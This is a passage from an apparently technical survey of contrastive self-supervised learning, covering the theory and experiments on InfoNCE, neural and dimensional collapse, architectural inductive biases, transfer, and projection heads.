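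Every pair of points appears in this sum with the same weight. Reassigning the points to different images only changes the order of the terms, so the loss stays the same.

The last step is a counting argument. Reassigning the points has the same effect on a probe as reassigning the labels, and there are at least $2^N/(2N)$ ways to divide $N$ images into two equal classes. A linear classifier in $d$ dimensions can produce only about $N^d$ different labellings of $N$ points. Even after adding all the labellings that nearly agree with one of these, there are too few to cover every division. Some assignment therefore leaves every linear probe with an error rate of at least

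$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log N}{N}}\right)$$

For 50,000 images and 128 dimensions, the inequality in the proof gives an error of at least 38%, compared with 50% for guessing. Bad assignments are typical, since by the same count fewer than one in $10^{100}$ allows a probe to get an error below 37%.

If a network's outputs lie on a sphere, the first step can't be to average them, because the average of different points on a sphere lies inside it. Saunshi and colleagues instead swap the outputs for two images' views. Each view of one image gets the output that the network gave to the other image's view with the same random crop and colour settings. This works when the program draws its settings in the same way for every image and different settings always produce different views.

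Wang and colleagues show that, with any number of classes $K$, a network can minimise the InfoNCE loss and still classify at about chance level. Suppose no two images share a view, and the network maps all views of an image to one point and spreads these points evenly over the sphere without regard to class. The loss is then at its minimum. With enough images, every region of the sphere contains nearly equal shares of all $K$ classes, so a classifier that assigns each region to one class is right about $1/K$ of the time. In their simulation with points around class centres, training without augmentation noise left the classes mixed together.

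These results show that if views are disjoint, no useful bound on a probe's error can depend only on the data, the augmentations, the number of dimensions and the value of the loss. Contrastive networks do classify well in practice, so something else must lead to the good arrangements, and the remaining candidates are the network's architecture and the way it trains.

### A less flexible network with a worse loss and better features

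Saunshi and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where each input is a list of 50 numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first ten. Augmentation leaves those ten unchanged and shrinks the other 40 towards zero by a random amount. The signs don't change, so no two inputs can produce the same view. All the networks they trained had 20 outputs.

| Network | Contrastive loss | Linear probe |
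|---|---|---|
| Ideal arrangement, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Scrambled arrangement, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The two-layer networks differ by 0.001 in loss but by 15 points in accuracy. The linear network has the highest loss and nearly perfect accuracy.

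A linear network's outputs are weighted sums of the 50 numbers. Such a sum is the same for all views of an input only if the last 40 numbers have zero weight, so that it depends only on the first ten, which determine the label. In the augmentation graph, an unrestricted network has a coordinate with eigenvalue 1 for each of the $2^{50}$ possible inputs, and its loss is the same whichever of them it uses. A linear network can compute only ten coordinates with eigenvalue 1, and its other 40 have eigenvalue 0.75.

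Saunshi and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for the spectral loss when the label equals one of the $k$ preserved numbers. The probe's error is at most $32k$ times the gap between the network's loss and the lowest loss any linear network can reach. This bound holds even though a more flexible network could reach a lower loss. The example favours linear networks by design, because the label is the sign of a weighted sum.

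### Images and text

They then trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. ResNet-18 is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. The other two, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, cut the image into patches and can combine distant patches from the first layer on. With the full set of SimCLR augmentations, all three reached similar accuracy at a similar loss. The architectures differed more when random cropping was removed, either alone or together with flipping.

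The differences between networks were largest when 16 pixels of every view were replaced with a 128-bit code computed from the source image. This guarantees that no two images share a view, though the pictures look almost unchanged. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than ResNet-18, but their accuracy was close to random guessing. ResNet-18 classified as well as it did without the code, though its loss was far from the minimum. Loss and accuracy were measured on new images, so overfitting to the training images can't explain the gap.

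ResNet-18 may be immune only to a few scattered pixels. In Chen, Luo and Li's experiments on feature suppression, a random number in extra image channels ruined SimCLR's representation.

Even with full augmentations, where the results were similar, the loss doesn't determine accuracy. In another experiment, Saunshi and colleagues trained a slightly modified ResNet with the standard augmentations, but subtracted the average representation of each view's class before computing the loss. The network had a low loss and poor accuracy. This procedure uses labels to find a bad solution, so it shows that a ResNet can reach one, though ordinary training evidently doesn't.

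The same pattern appeared in text. In an experiment on news articles from four topics, views were made by deleting 30% of the words. A transformer achieved a very low contrastive loss, but a probe on it failed to classify the articles by topic. A model that averages a learned vector for each word had a somewhat worse loss, but a probe on it reached about 90% accuracy. When the training was repeated with only two output dimensions, a plot showed that the transformer had matched the views of each article almost perfectly, but the points for the four topics covered the same parts of the circle.

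### Groups that a network cannot split

A limited network can't reach every arrangement, and two theories describe which ones remain. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, consider clusters of views that the network can mark, by outputting 1 on the cluster and 0 everywhere else. To express that the network can't divide a cluster $S$ any further, they take any single output $g$ that it can compute and compare partners with unrelated views from the same cluster:

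$$Q_S(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\right]}$$

If $g$ could split the cluster into two halves without separating any partners, $Q_S(g)$ would be 0. They assume that $Q_S(g)$ is at least β for every cluster and every output the network can compute, and call such clusters "minimal implementable clusters". Each may consist of thousands of disconnected pieces of the augmentation graph, as long as the network can't separate them.

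Suppose there are $m$ such clusters, the network has exactly $m$ outputs, and partners fall into different clusters with probability at most α. If every image in a cluster has the same label, the average squared error of the best linear probe is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-\alpha}$$

where $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the shares of views in the largest and smallest cluster. With ten equal clusters, α = 0.01 and β = 0.2, this is about 0.06. The number of disconnected pieces doesn't appear in the bound, whereas the theory for unrestricted networks needs at least one output for each piece.

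HaoChen and Ma also discuss four clusters at the corners of a square, this time in the input space. Suppose the four images from the earlier example are arranged this way, with animals differing from left to right and backgrounds from top to bottom. A linear network can rotate or stretch the square, but opposite corners stay opposite, so it can't make the swap that turned network A into network B. Its two outputs recover the animal and the background. However, if the label grouped the images by diagonals, the linear network would reach at most 75% accuracy, and only a more flexible network could bring the corners with the same label together. The restriction helps when the labels follow groupings that the network can compute.

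More flexible networks need more outputs. On a version of the 50-number data, a linear network needs only ten outputs to recover a label that equals one of the ten preserved numbers. A one-layer network with a simple nonlinearity can handle any label that depends on those ten, but the proof uses $2^{10}$, or 1,024, outputs. An unrestricted network with as many as $2^{40}$ outputs can minimise the loss and still be useless to a probe.

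To see whether real networks have such limits, HaoChen and Ma trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and measured the average squared distance between partners, after rescaling the outputs to be uncorrelated with equal variance. As the number of outputs grew from ten to 300, the distance rose from 0.053 to 0.459 for ResNet-101 and from 0.072 to 0.389 for a vision transformer. Saunshi and colleagues' classifier traced views to their sources accurately enough to imply that an unrestricted network with 300 outputs could reach about 0.02 or less, at least within one class of 5,000 images. The trained networks' values were far higher, though training for more than 200 epochs might have lowered them somewhat by finding better-matched outputs.

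Both the bound and the experiment use a relative of the spectral loss. *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations* (Parulekar, Collins and colleagues, 2023) analyzes InfoNCE itself, with a finite number of negatives. Its networks have $d$ outputs that are each +1 or −1, giving $2^d$ possible representations. The paper assumes that if an output differs between two images in a cluster, it also differs between some image in that cluster and one of its own views. A network that divided the dog images into two groups would therefore have to separate some dog image from a crop of itself. This can hold even if no two dog images share a view, provided their views are so intermingled that the network can't avoid such a split.

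Assume also that the network can keep every cluster whole and spread the images evenly over all $2^d$ representations. Parulekar and colleagues proved that, for a low enough temperature and more than three outputs, the networks that minimise InfoNCE are exactly those that do both. Intuitively, splitting a cluster separates some partners and can't improve a spread that is already even. A wide enough two-layer classifier on top can then reproduce without error any two-way label that is constant on each cluster.

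Without the restriction, the guarantee no longer holds. One can construct a dataset on which an unrestricted network can minimise InfoNCE while every classifier that uses its representations has an error of at least 50%. Unlike in the square example, information is lost here, because many images have to share each of the $2^d$ representations and the network can assign equal numbers of images from two classes to each one.

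The result extends to data that doesn't allow a perfect arrangement, but only under severe conditions. The number of negatives has to grow faster than $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of outputs, and $2^d$ is already over a million for 20 outputs.

The 16 replaced pixels violate the assumption about clusters, because an output that reads one bit of the code splits the dogs roughly in half without separating any dog from its own views. Taken literally, the assumption also fails for ordinary images if each class is one cluster. Saunshi and colleagues' ResNet-18 learned to tell 5,000 images of one class apart while keeping the views of each together. A ResNet can therefore split classes in a way the assumption rules out, at least on its training images, so the theories can only describe the solutions that contrastive training tends to reach. The 50-number experiment is consistent with this, since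 one change to the training procedure raised the two-layer networks' accuracy by 15 points.

### When partners always agree on something

Another line of theory studies whether contrastive training recovers the hidden factors that generated the data, such as an object's shape, position and colour. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky et al., 2026) treats these factors as a point on a sphere and analyses when a network reproduces that point up to a rotation or reflection. Its "diversity condition" requires that an image's partner could come from any part of the sphere where there is data, even if nearby points are far more likely. If partners follow a standard bell-shaped distribution that covers the whole sphere, every network that minimises InfoNCE with unlimited negatives recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection.

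Ordinary augmentations break the condition because they leave some factors unchanged, as when cropping a photo of a dog leaves it a photo of a dog. Diversity connects every pair of points in the graph, but holding a factor fixed splits the graph into separate pieces, one for each value of that factor. Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that a faithful representation is then no longer optimal, because a map that shrinks the varying factors relative to the fixed ones has a strictly lower loss than any rotation.

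The experiments used data generated in five ways from points on an ordinary sphere, and measured how much of the variation in the true coordinates a linear readout could explain. With diverse partners, the readout from a general-purpose network explained at least 99% of the variation in all five cases. The next experiments kept the first coordinate fixed between partners.

| How the data arise from the points | General-purpose network | Network with the right structure built in |
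|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Random invertible network | 0.13 | not available |
| Rotated patches | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Spiral twist | 0.72 | 1.00 |

For unchanged points, the general-purpose network had the lower loss, 5.71 against 6.06. Its score was 0.06, which is too low to be explained by losing only the varying coordinates. Each of the three coordinates accounts for a third of the variation, so a readout that recovered only the fixed one would score about 0.33. The network had therefore scrambled even the fixed coordinate, on which partners always agreed, as the permutation argument allows. In ten dimensions, fixing a single coordinate lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.02 for linearly generated data.

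Zaliaduonis and colleagues corrected the loss by drawing negatives that share the fixed factors, which in practice means using more views of the same image. This helped only in part. Faithful representations minimise the loss again, but so do other representations, and the general-purpose network scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The network with built-in structure did better, but designing it requires knowing how the data arose, which nobody knows for photographs.

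A ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a fully connected network, each with about 11 million weights, were trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The ResNet classified best and the fully connected network worst with every set of augmentations tested, and the gap grew without cropping. The true factors behind a photograph are unknown, so the experiment measured only classification accuracy.

### Which outcome to expect

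Giving paired views the same representation can merge images that share views and scramble images that don't. The outcome depends on the views and the network.

| Do images share views? | Network | Arrangement of images | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, mostly within classes | Few outputs | Linked images come close together or merge | Accurate |
| Yes, often across classes | Few outputs | Classes come close together or merge | Poor |
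| No | Unrestricted | Separate points, in any order | Near chance for almost every order |
| No | Tends to treat similar images alike | Similar images stay together | Accurate if the similar images share a class |
| No | Picks up a code that identifies each image | Follows the code | Near chance |

Ordinary training on photographs seems closest to the fourth row. Different photographs rarely produce exactly the same view, so whether the network represents two cars similarly depends on whether it gives slightly different wheels nearly the same output. The network, as well as the augmentations, therefore determines which views count as shared. This would explain why architecture matters more with weak augmentations than with strong ones, which make views of different images more alike.

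One result doesn't fit this account. When Saunshi and colleagues used either the first or the second half of a news article as a view, both the transformer and a recurrent network, which reads the words in order, failed to classify the articles by topic. Adding the full article as a third possible view made both succeed. Full articles are less likely to coincide than halves, so the change reduced the overlap between views, and by the reasoning above accuracy should have fallen. Saunshi and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the networks had failed because they had never seen a full article before the test. Averaging the representations of an article's views, instead of giving the network the full text, produced almost the same results.

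## Does collapse always hurt later tasks, and does preventing it help?

A network that has collapsed its inputs into a few tight groups may be excellent for one task and useless for another, because the harm from merging depends on the labels. Researchers disagree about how collapse affects transfer, the reuse of a trained network's features on a new task. They have studied this mainly in supervised networks, where collapse is strongest.

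### The dispute over transfer

In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021), Galanti, György and Hutter argue that neural collapse extends to classes the network has never seen, and that this is why its features work on them. They trained image classifiers on 5 to 60 source classes, removed the final layer and froze the rest. For each test they drew five new classes and fitted a simple linear classifier to a few labelled images of each. On mini-ImageNet, this gave 58.1% accuracy with one labelled image per class and 72.0% with five, compared with 20% for guessing. MetaOptNet, a method designed for learning from very few labelled examples (few-shot learning), had reached 62.6% and 78.6%.

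They also tracked CDNV, the spread within classes relative to the distance between classes. CDNV fell during training on the training images, on new images of the source classes and on the target classes. When they trained on more source classes, the source classes collapsed less, the target classes collapsed more, and few-shot accuracy rose.

Their theory treats each class as one sample from a large population of classes. If source and target classes come from the same population, the expected CDNV of new classes is at most the average CDNV of the source classes plus terms that shrink as the number of source classes grows. A low CDNV $V$ in turn limits the errors of a classifier that picks the nearest class mean. With $k$ classes and $n$ labelled images of each, its error rate is at most

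$$16\,(k-1)\,V\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For five classes and five labelled images, the bound is about 77 times $V$, so it guarantees better accuracy than guessing only if $V$ is below about 0.01. The bound explains why collapse of the target classes would help, but it is too loose to predict the accuracies above.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) argues that neural collapse can hurt later tasks. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common kinds of image, and a network learns only to sort them into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. If the network collapses completely, even on new images, it maps every image to one of two points. A classifier using only those points can name just one kind per group, so it is right at most 20% of the time on the original ten kinds.

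Real networks do not collapse completely. Hui and colleagues trained several architectures on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The features of the training images often collapsed almost completely, but those of new images never did.

To test whether partial collapse also does damage, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with only two labels, one for four kinds of vehicle and one for four kinds of animal. They saved copies of the network at several points in training, then fine-tuned all the weights of each copy to recognise the eight original classes. Copies in which the features of the training images had collapsed more were less accurate after fine-tuning. The same happened when a small network first learned to separate odd from even handwritten digits and then had to name each digit.

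The digit result comes from 100 test images, so each image counts for one percentage point. The copies also trained for different lengths of time, so something else that changes with training time might have caused the drop, though its direction is consistent with the two-point argument.

The two designs differ in almost every respect.

| | Galanti and colleagues | Hui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
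| Classes in the first training | 5 to 60 | 2 |
| Later task | Five classes the network has not seen | The same kinds of image, with finer labels |
| Training on the later task | A new linear layer on frozen features | Fine-tuning of the whole network |
| Collapse they compared with later accuracy | Mainly that of the target classes | That of the first task's training images |
| Result | More collapse went with higher accuracy | More collapse went with lower accuracy |

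The findings are compatible because collapse of the training classes and collapse of the later task's classes are different quantities. When Galanti and colleagues lowered the learning rate, the training classes collapsed more, the later task's classes collapsed less, and few-shot accuracy generally got worse. They attribute this to overfitting to the training classes. Hui and colleagues found a similar split when they increased the number of training images from 12,500 to 50,000, with more collapse on new images and less on the training images.

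The remaining disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. Hui and colleagues use the word only for features that converge to single points as training continues, whatever the size of the training set. Galanti and colleagues use it for a falling CDNV, and on most of their datasets the target classes stayed much more spread out than the source classes. Both sets of experiments suggest that later tasks benefit when their own classes are tight and far apart, and that making the training classes even tighter doesn't reliably achieve this. Lee and colleagues also found that transfer in their supervised contrastive networks was best at an intermediate spread.

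Strong collapse may also be useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with more collapse were better at flagging images from unfamiliar datasets (a correlation of 0.77), but gave worse features for classifying those images (a correlation of −0.60). The layers also differed in depth, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of collapse.

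Harun and colleagues encourage collapse in one part of the network and prevent it in another. A fixed projector with a simplex arrangement encourages collapse near the output, where the network flags unfamiliar images. In the encoder, an extra loss prevents collapse by pushing each representation away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, which leaves features for later tasks. They report that the method did well both at flagging unfamiliar images and on later tasks.

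### Collapse along one line

CDNV counts spread in every direction, but only some of it can cause mistakes. If two class means lie to the left and right of each other, a point that moves up or down stays just as far on its own side of the boundary. Luthra and colleagues, in their work on directional neural collapse, therefore use the directional CDNV, which counts only the spread along the line between the two means:

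$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij}^\top\, \Sigma_i\, u_{ij}}{\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the class means, $u_{ij}$ is the unit vector from one to the other, and $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of class $i$. The numerator is the variance of class $i$ along that line.

Suppose two class means are 4 apart. Each class has a total variance of 8, of which 0.25 lies along the line between the means. The ordinary CDNV, defined without the 2 in the denominator, is (8 + 8)/16 = 1, which suggests that the classes overlap heavily. The directional CDNV is 0.25/16, or about 0.016.

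A classifier that knows the true means makes a mistake only when a point lies more than halfway towards the other mean. For any distribution with this variance, the probability of a mistake is at most $4\tilde V_{ij}$, which is 6.25% in the example. If the features were normally distributed, it would be about 3 in 100,000. Without such an assumption, 4 is the smallest constant for which the bound always holds.

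In practice the classifier has to estimate the means from $m$ labelled images of each class, and here the other directions matter again. For two classes with the same total variance and at least ten labelled images each, Luthra and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error} \;\le\; 4\tilde V + \left(\sqrt{\frac{4}{m}\left(V^2+\frac{V}{4}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{V}{m}} + \sqrt{E}\right)^2$$

where $V$ is the ordinary CDNV, $\tilde V$ is the directional one averaged over the two classes, and $E$ is a smaller term that depends on outliers and shrinks like $1/m^2$. In the example, 100 labelled images per class give a guarantee of about 18% error. With ten, the guarantee exceeds 100% and is empty. Spread away from the line does no harm once the classifier knows where the means are, but it makes them harder to find from a few examples.

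A network can keep several features under this version of collapse, whereas the earlier red bird example showed that it can't collapse completely by both species and colour. Suppose a representation has one axis for bird or car and another for red or blue, with values of +1 and −1 on each. Red birds and blue birds are then 2 apart, so the bird class hasn't collapsed to a point. But all birds have the same value on the bird-or-car axis, so the directional CDNV is 0 for that task, as it is for sorting by colour.

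Luthra and colleagues prove that something close to this arrangement is necessary. If two balanced labellings are independent and the directional CDNV is small, the lines between class means in one labelling must be nearly perpendicular to those in the other. For two-way tasks whose class means are equally far apart, the angle is at least 78 degrees when the directional CDNV is 0.01.

They tested this on generated images in which colour, background style, shape and size varied independently. In a ResNet-18 trained without labels, the lines for different labellings overlapped substantially at the start and became almost perpendicular during training.

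Luthra and colleagues trained networks on mini-ImageNet with four self-supervised methods, and the directional CDNV fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.125. For two classes and well-estimated means, the lowest final value guarantees an error rate of at most 12.5%, while the highest guarantees at most 50%, which is the error rate of random guessing.

In a test with few labels, they took encoders trained by others and used each one to separate two randomly chosen mini-ImageNet classes, with five repeats per setting. Their bound followed the measured error and fell below 50% with a moderate number of labelled images, where an earlier bound stayed above 50%. The image-only encoders had already seen these classes, because they were trained on ImageNet, which includes mini-ImageNet. Tasks with many classes are harder to certify because the bound adds up the errors against every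 other class, which gives 99 terms for 100 classes.

### Keeping what the augmentations change

Low spread along the class axes leaves room for other features, but training a network to match views still encourages it to discard whatever the augmentations change. In *InfoNCE*, a study of the gap between contrastive theory and practice, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that incentive by changing the loss.

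Like Zaliaduonis and colleagues, they picture each image as the product of hidden factors. Earlier theory had shown that InfoNCE recovers such factors if all of them vary equally between partners. Ordinary augmentations don't work like that, since colour distortion changes the hue a lot and the outline of a dog hardly at all. Rusak and colleagues therefore assume that the probability of a partner with factors $z^+$, given an image with factors $z$, is proportional to

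$$\exp\left(-\sum_k \lambda_k\,(z_k^+ - z_k)^2\right)$$

A large $\lambda_k$ means that factor $k$ barely changes between partners, and a small one means that it changes a lot. Their loss, AnInfoNCE (short for anisotropic InfoNCE), has the same form as InfoNCE but replaces cosine similarity with a weighted distance:

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{-D(x,x^+)}}{e^{-D(x,x^+)}+\sum_i e^{-D(x,x_i^-)}}, \qquad D(x,x')=\sum_k \hat\lambda_k\,\big(f_k(x)-f_k(x')\big)^2$$

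AnInfoNCE trains the weights $\hat\lambda_k$ along with the network $f$, while ordinary InfoNCE keeps all the weights equal. With equal weights, if hue differs between partners, an output that varies with hue pushes them apart, and the network can lower the loss by dropping hue. AnInfoNCE can also lower the loss by keeping the hue output and giving it a small weight.

Rusak and colleagues proved that a network minimising this loss recovers all the factors, up to rotations among factors with the same $\lambda$. The proof assumes that the negatives are spread evenly over a sphere and that partners follow the formula above. Under these assumptions, every factor can change at least a little between partners, so the result is consistent with Zaliaduonis and colleagues' finding that InfoNCE fails when partners always agree on a factor.

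The first experiments were designed to satisfy these assumptions. A random invertible network turned ten hidden factors into observations, and five of the factors changed more between partners than the other five. A linear readout of AnInfoNCE's output recovered both groups over a wide range of settings. With InfoNCE, a linear readout explained almost none of the variation in the factors that changed more. A later experiment used a generative model to turn ten factors into images of handwritten digits, with a different $\lambda$ from 5 to 50 for each factor. Linear readouts explained 99.7% of the variation in the factors with AnInfoNCE and 77.4% with InfoNCE.

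For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, whose true factors are unknown, the researchers made views with SimCLR's usual augmentations and measured how well a linear readout of the encoder's output could detect five colour alterations. Guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Loss | Average augmentation readout | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 57.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 80.5% | 88.4% |
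| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE, without rescaling outputs to length 1 | 91.2% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 79.3% | 59.0% |

The new loss kept more of the information that the augmentations change, but classification got worse. On ImageNet, readout rose by five points while class accuracy fell by nine. The kind of information kept also matters. On CIFAR-10, readout rose by 34 points for brightness but only 10 for hue, although a later task is more likely to depend on hue.

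### Why recovering more made classification worse

Rusak and colleagues looked for the cause of the trade-off by changing one part of the experiment at a time. They went back to handwritten digits, where the trade-off had not appeared, and changed only how the views were made, using ordinary augmentations instead of the generative model. The trade-off then appeared. AnInfoNCE explained 44% of the variation in the factors, compared with 34% for InfoNCE, but its class accuracy was 94%, compared with 97%.

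The same pattern appeared in a set of computer-rendered objects with seven classes and ten known factors. With views made by augmentation, replacing InfoNCE with AnInfoNCE lowered class accuracy from 100% to 84%. With views made by changing the true factors, class accuracy was 100% under both losses, and the share of variation that a nonlinear readout could explain rose from 24% to 94%.

Their explanation is that real augmentations don't produce the partners the loss assumes. When they mapped augmented digits back into the generative model's factors, the partners didn't follow a bell curve around the original image, and some formed two separate clusters. Factors that hardly change also have very large $\lambda$ values, which may leave the loss so flat that training makes little progress. AnInfoNCE needed larger batches in such cases.

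The trade-off disappeared on the rendered objects when the researchers used a single augmentation.

| Only augmentation | Class accuracy, InfoNCE | Class accuracy, AnInfoNCE | Variation in factors explained, InfoNCE | Variation in factors explained, AnInfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 14% | 37% | 10% | 44% |
| Large crops | 26% | 47% | 23% | 41% |
| Rotation | 29% | 48% | 30% | 31% |
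| Colour changes | 90% | 98% | 41% | 85% |

Crops alone produced poor classifiers with either loss, given that guessing among seven classes gives 14%. Colour changes alone worked well on these objects but not on photographs. A CIFAR-10 network trained with only colour changes as augmentation reached 48.6%, compared with 90.9% for the full set. Photographs need several augmentations at once, and Rusak and colleagues suspect that one weight per factor is too simple to describe their combined effect.

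The experiments with the true factors show that recovering more information needn't reduce accuracy, but they don't show how to avoid the loss on photographs. The tests on photographs also used classes such as "dog" and "truck", for which colour matters little. A network that retains hue might have done better at naming flowers or birds.

### Several invariances at once

Leave-one-out contrastive learning, Xiao and colleagues' method with several projectors, improved species recognition in the earlier comparison, but it had trained with more augmentations than ordinary MoCo. In a fairer comparison, every network trained with colour changes, rotation and random changes of texture. On iNaturalist, ordinary MoCo reached 39.5% and the leave-one-out version 41.7%. A variant that also gives each projector its own copy of the encoder's last block, with a probe trained on all the outputs together,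 reached 45.9%. Ordinary MoCo with the same extra blocks reached 43.4%, so roughly 3.9 of the variant's 6.4-point gain over ordinary MoCo came from the extra blocks, and 2.5 from making each output sensitive to a different augmentation.

With that variant one can also see which information each task uses, by giving a linear probe only some of the outputs.

| Outputs the probe reads | 100 ImageNet classes | iNaturalist species | Corrupted ImageNet images |
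|---|---|---|---|
| Fully invariant output only | 78.5% | 38.5% | 48.0% |
| Invariant and colour-sensitive | 79.7% | 42.9% | 47.1% |
| Invariant and rotation-sensitive | 81.5% | 41.4% | 52.6% |
| Invariant and texture-sensitive | 80.3% | 43.0% | 44.1% |
| All four | 82.2% | 45.9% | 48.0% |

Each extra output improved recognition of ordinary objects and of species, so full invariance had removed something useful for both. On images degraded by noise, blur or simulated weather (last column), the texture output lowered accuracy by about four points. Xiao and colleagues explain that texture is a strong cue for ImageNet classes, so the probe relies on it and fails when the corruption alters it. Discarding texture protects a classifier against such changes, provided the later task doesn't depend on texture.

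The design of the views also matters. A simpler scheme leaves the original view unaltered and applies one augmentation to each extra view. When tested with colour changes, it reached 74.9% on the 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 81.1% for leave-one-out training. Without colour distortion in the original view, the network could too easily match it to another view of the same image.

*Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) adapts the idea to music. It applies the usual random chain of augmentations and records which ones each clip received, rather than making a special view for each augmentation. For the output that should retain pitch, for example, two clips from the same recording count as a positive pair only if neither has had its pitch altered.

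Both methods protect only the features targeted by the augmentations a designer has listed. Other features, such as the background, get no output of their own.

### Why more features can mean less accuracy

A representation may also work less well for one task because it is useful for many. *The Trade-off Between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined this by varying the unlabelled data. Universality means usefulness across many tasks, and label efficiency means that a probe learns a given task from few labels.

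One study trained a ResNet-18 with MoCo on CINIC-10, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-10, and then trained new networks on larger mixtures that also contained house numbers, traffic signs and small ImageNet pictures. As the mixture grew, average accuracy over the four datasets rose from 18.3% to 20.1%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.5% to 76.4%.

Their explanation comes from a linear model with $T$ tasks, which share some features and each have private features of their own. Augmentation changes neither kind, so contrastive training on the mixture of tasks keeps both. But the network's weights have a limited total size, and a private feature varies less across the mixture because it appears in only one task's images. In the simplest case, with as many private as shared features, the variance of a private feature in the output is $1/T$ of a shared one's.

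Such a representation contains every feature, and a probe could amplify the faint ones with unlimited labels, but not reliably with few. Shi and colleagues' bound on the probe's error is $\sqrt{T}$ times larger than the bound for a network trained on the target task's images alone. Since the bound falls with the square root of the number of labels, a mixture of four tasks requires four times as many labels for the same guarantee. The specialised network, however, lacks the other tasks' private features, and no number of labels can make up for that.

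This suggests a second possible reason for AnInfoNCE's lower class accuracy, besides the mismatch that Rusak and colleagues identified. An encoder that also has to represent brightness and contrast may give less weight to the features that identify the object.

Weakly represented features are easier to recover than missing ones. Shi and colleagues compared a linear probe, fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with an added contrastive loss on the labelled images, all using the full CIFAR-10 training set.

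| Method | Pre-trained on CINIC-10 only | Pre-trained on all four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Fine-tuning with a contrastive loss | 94.5% | 93.7% |

The probe lost almost 13 points when the training data became more varied, while fine-tuning lost less than one. The added contrastive loss also helped with larger models. It raised accuracy on traffic signs from 76.5% to 81.3% with MoCo v3, an image encoder whose weights stayed frozen while a small added network learned the task. The CIFAR-10 comparison can't show that the class features survived in the encoder, because fine-tuning used 50,000 labelled images, enough for a ResNet-18 to learn many of those features again.

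## Why do earlier layers keep features that the output has lost?

The contrastive loss acts on the projector's output, but engineers discard the projector and give classifiers the encoder's output. The practice goes back to SimCLR (2020), in which Chen and colleagues found that a linear probe did substantially better on the projector's input than on its output. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) still gives this as the reason for discarding the projector.

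*The Geometry of Projection Heads* has newer figures, from SimCLR with a ResNet-18 encoder on CIFAR-10.

| Projector | Probe on the encoder's output | Probe on the projector's output |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| Two layers | 73.4% | 56.5% |
| Three layers | 75.2% | 51.1% |

With a deeper projector, probes performed better on the encoder's features and worse on the projector's output. The paper doesn't name the labels these probes predicted. Its other probes predicted the angle of a rotated image, so the gap between the encoder and the projector output may partly reflect lost information about orientation rather than class.

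The projector computes its output from the encoder's, so it can lose information but can't add any. Some difference in what they retain is therefore unsurprising, but this doesn't explain why the encoder keeps what the projector loses. Training adjusts both to lower the same loss, and an encoder that discarded colour would lower it as much as a projector that did.

The projector changes what the encoder learns. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs with different projectors and probed the output of the ResNet-50 encoder each time. Probe accuracy was 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear projector, 61.1% with a single linear layer and 51.5% with no projector. Without a projector, the encoder's output underwent dimensional collapse.

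### Two ways to lose a dimension

Jing and colleagues traced dimensional collapse to two causes in linear networks. The first is strong augmentation. If a single layer has weights $W$, training changes them according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W X, \qquad X = \Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1$$

where $\Sigma_0$ measures how much different images differ in each direction of the input, and $\Sigma_1$ how much two views of the same image differ. If $X$ stays fixed, the weights along a direction grow or shrink by a factor of $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the value of $X$ in that direction. Suppose images differ by 1 along some direction and views by 1.5. Then $\lambda$ is −0.5, and after 10 units of time the weights have shrunk to 0.7% of their starting size.

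The other cause operates even when augmentation is mild, but only in networks with more than one layer. Jing and colleagues showed that two successive linear layers line up during training, so that each direction passes through one scaling factor in the first layer, $\sigma_1$, and one in the second, $\sigma_2$. The first factor then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = \sigma_1\,\sigma_2^2\,(v^\top X v)$$

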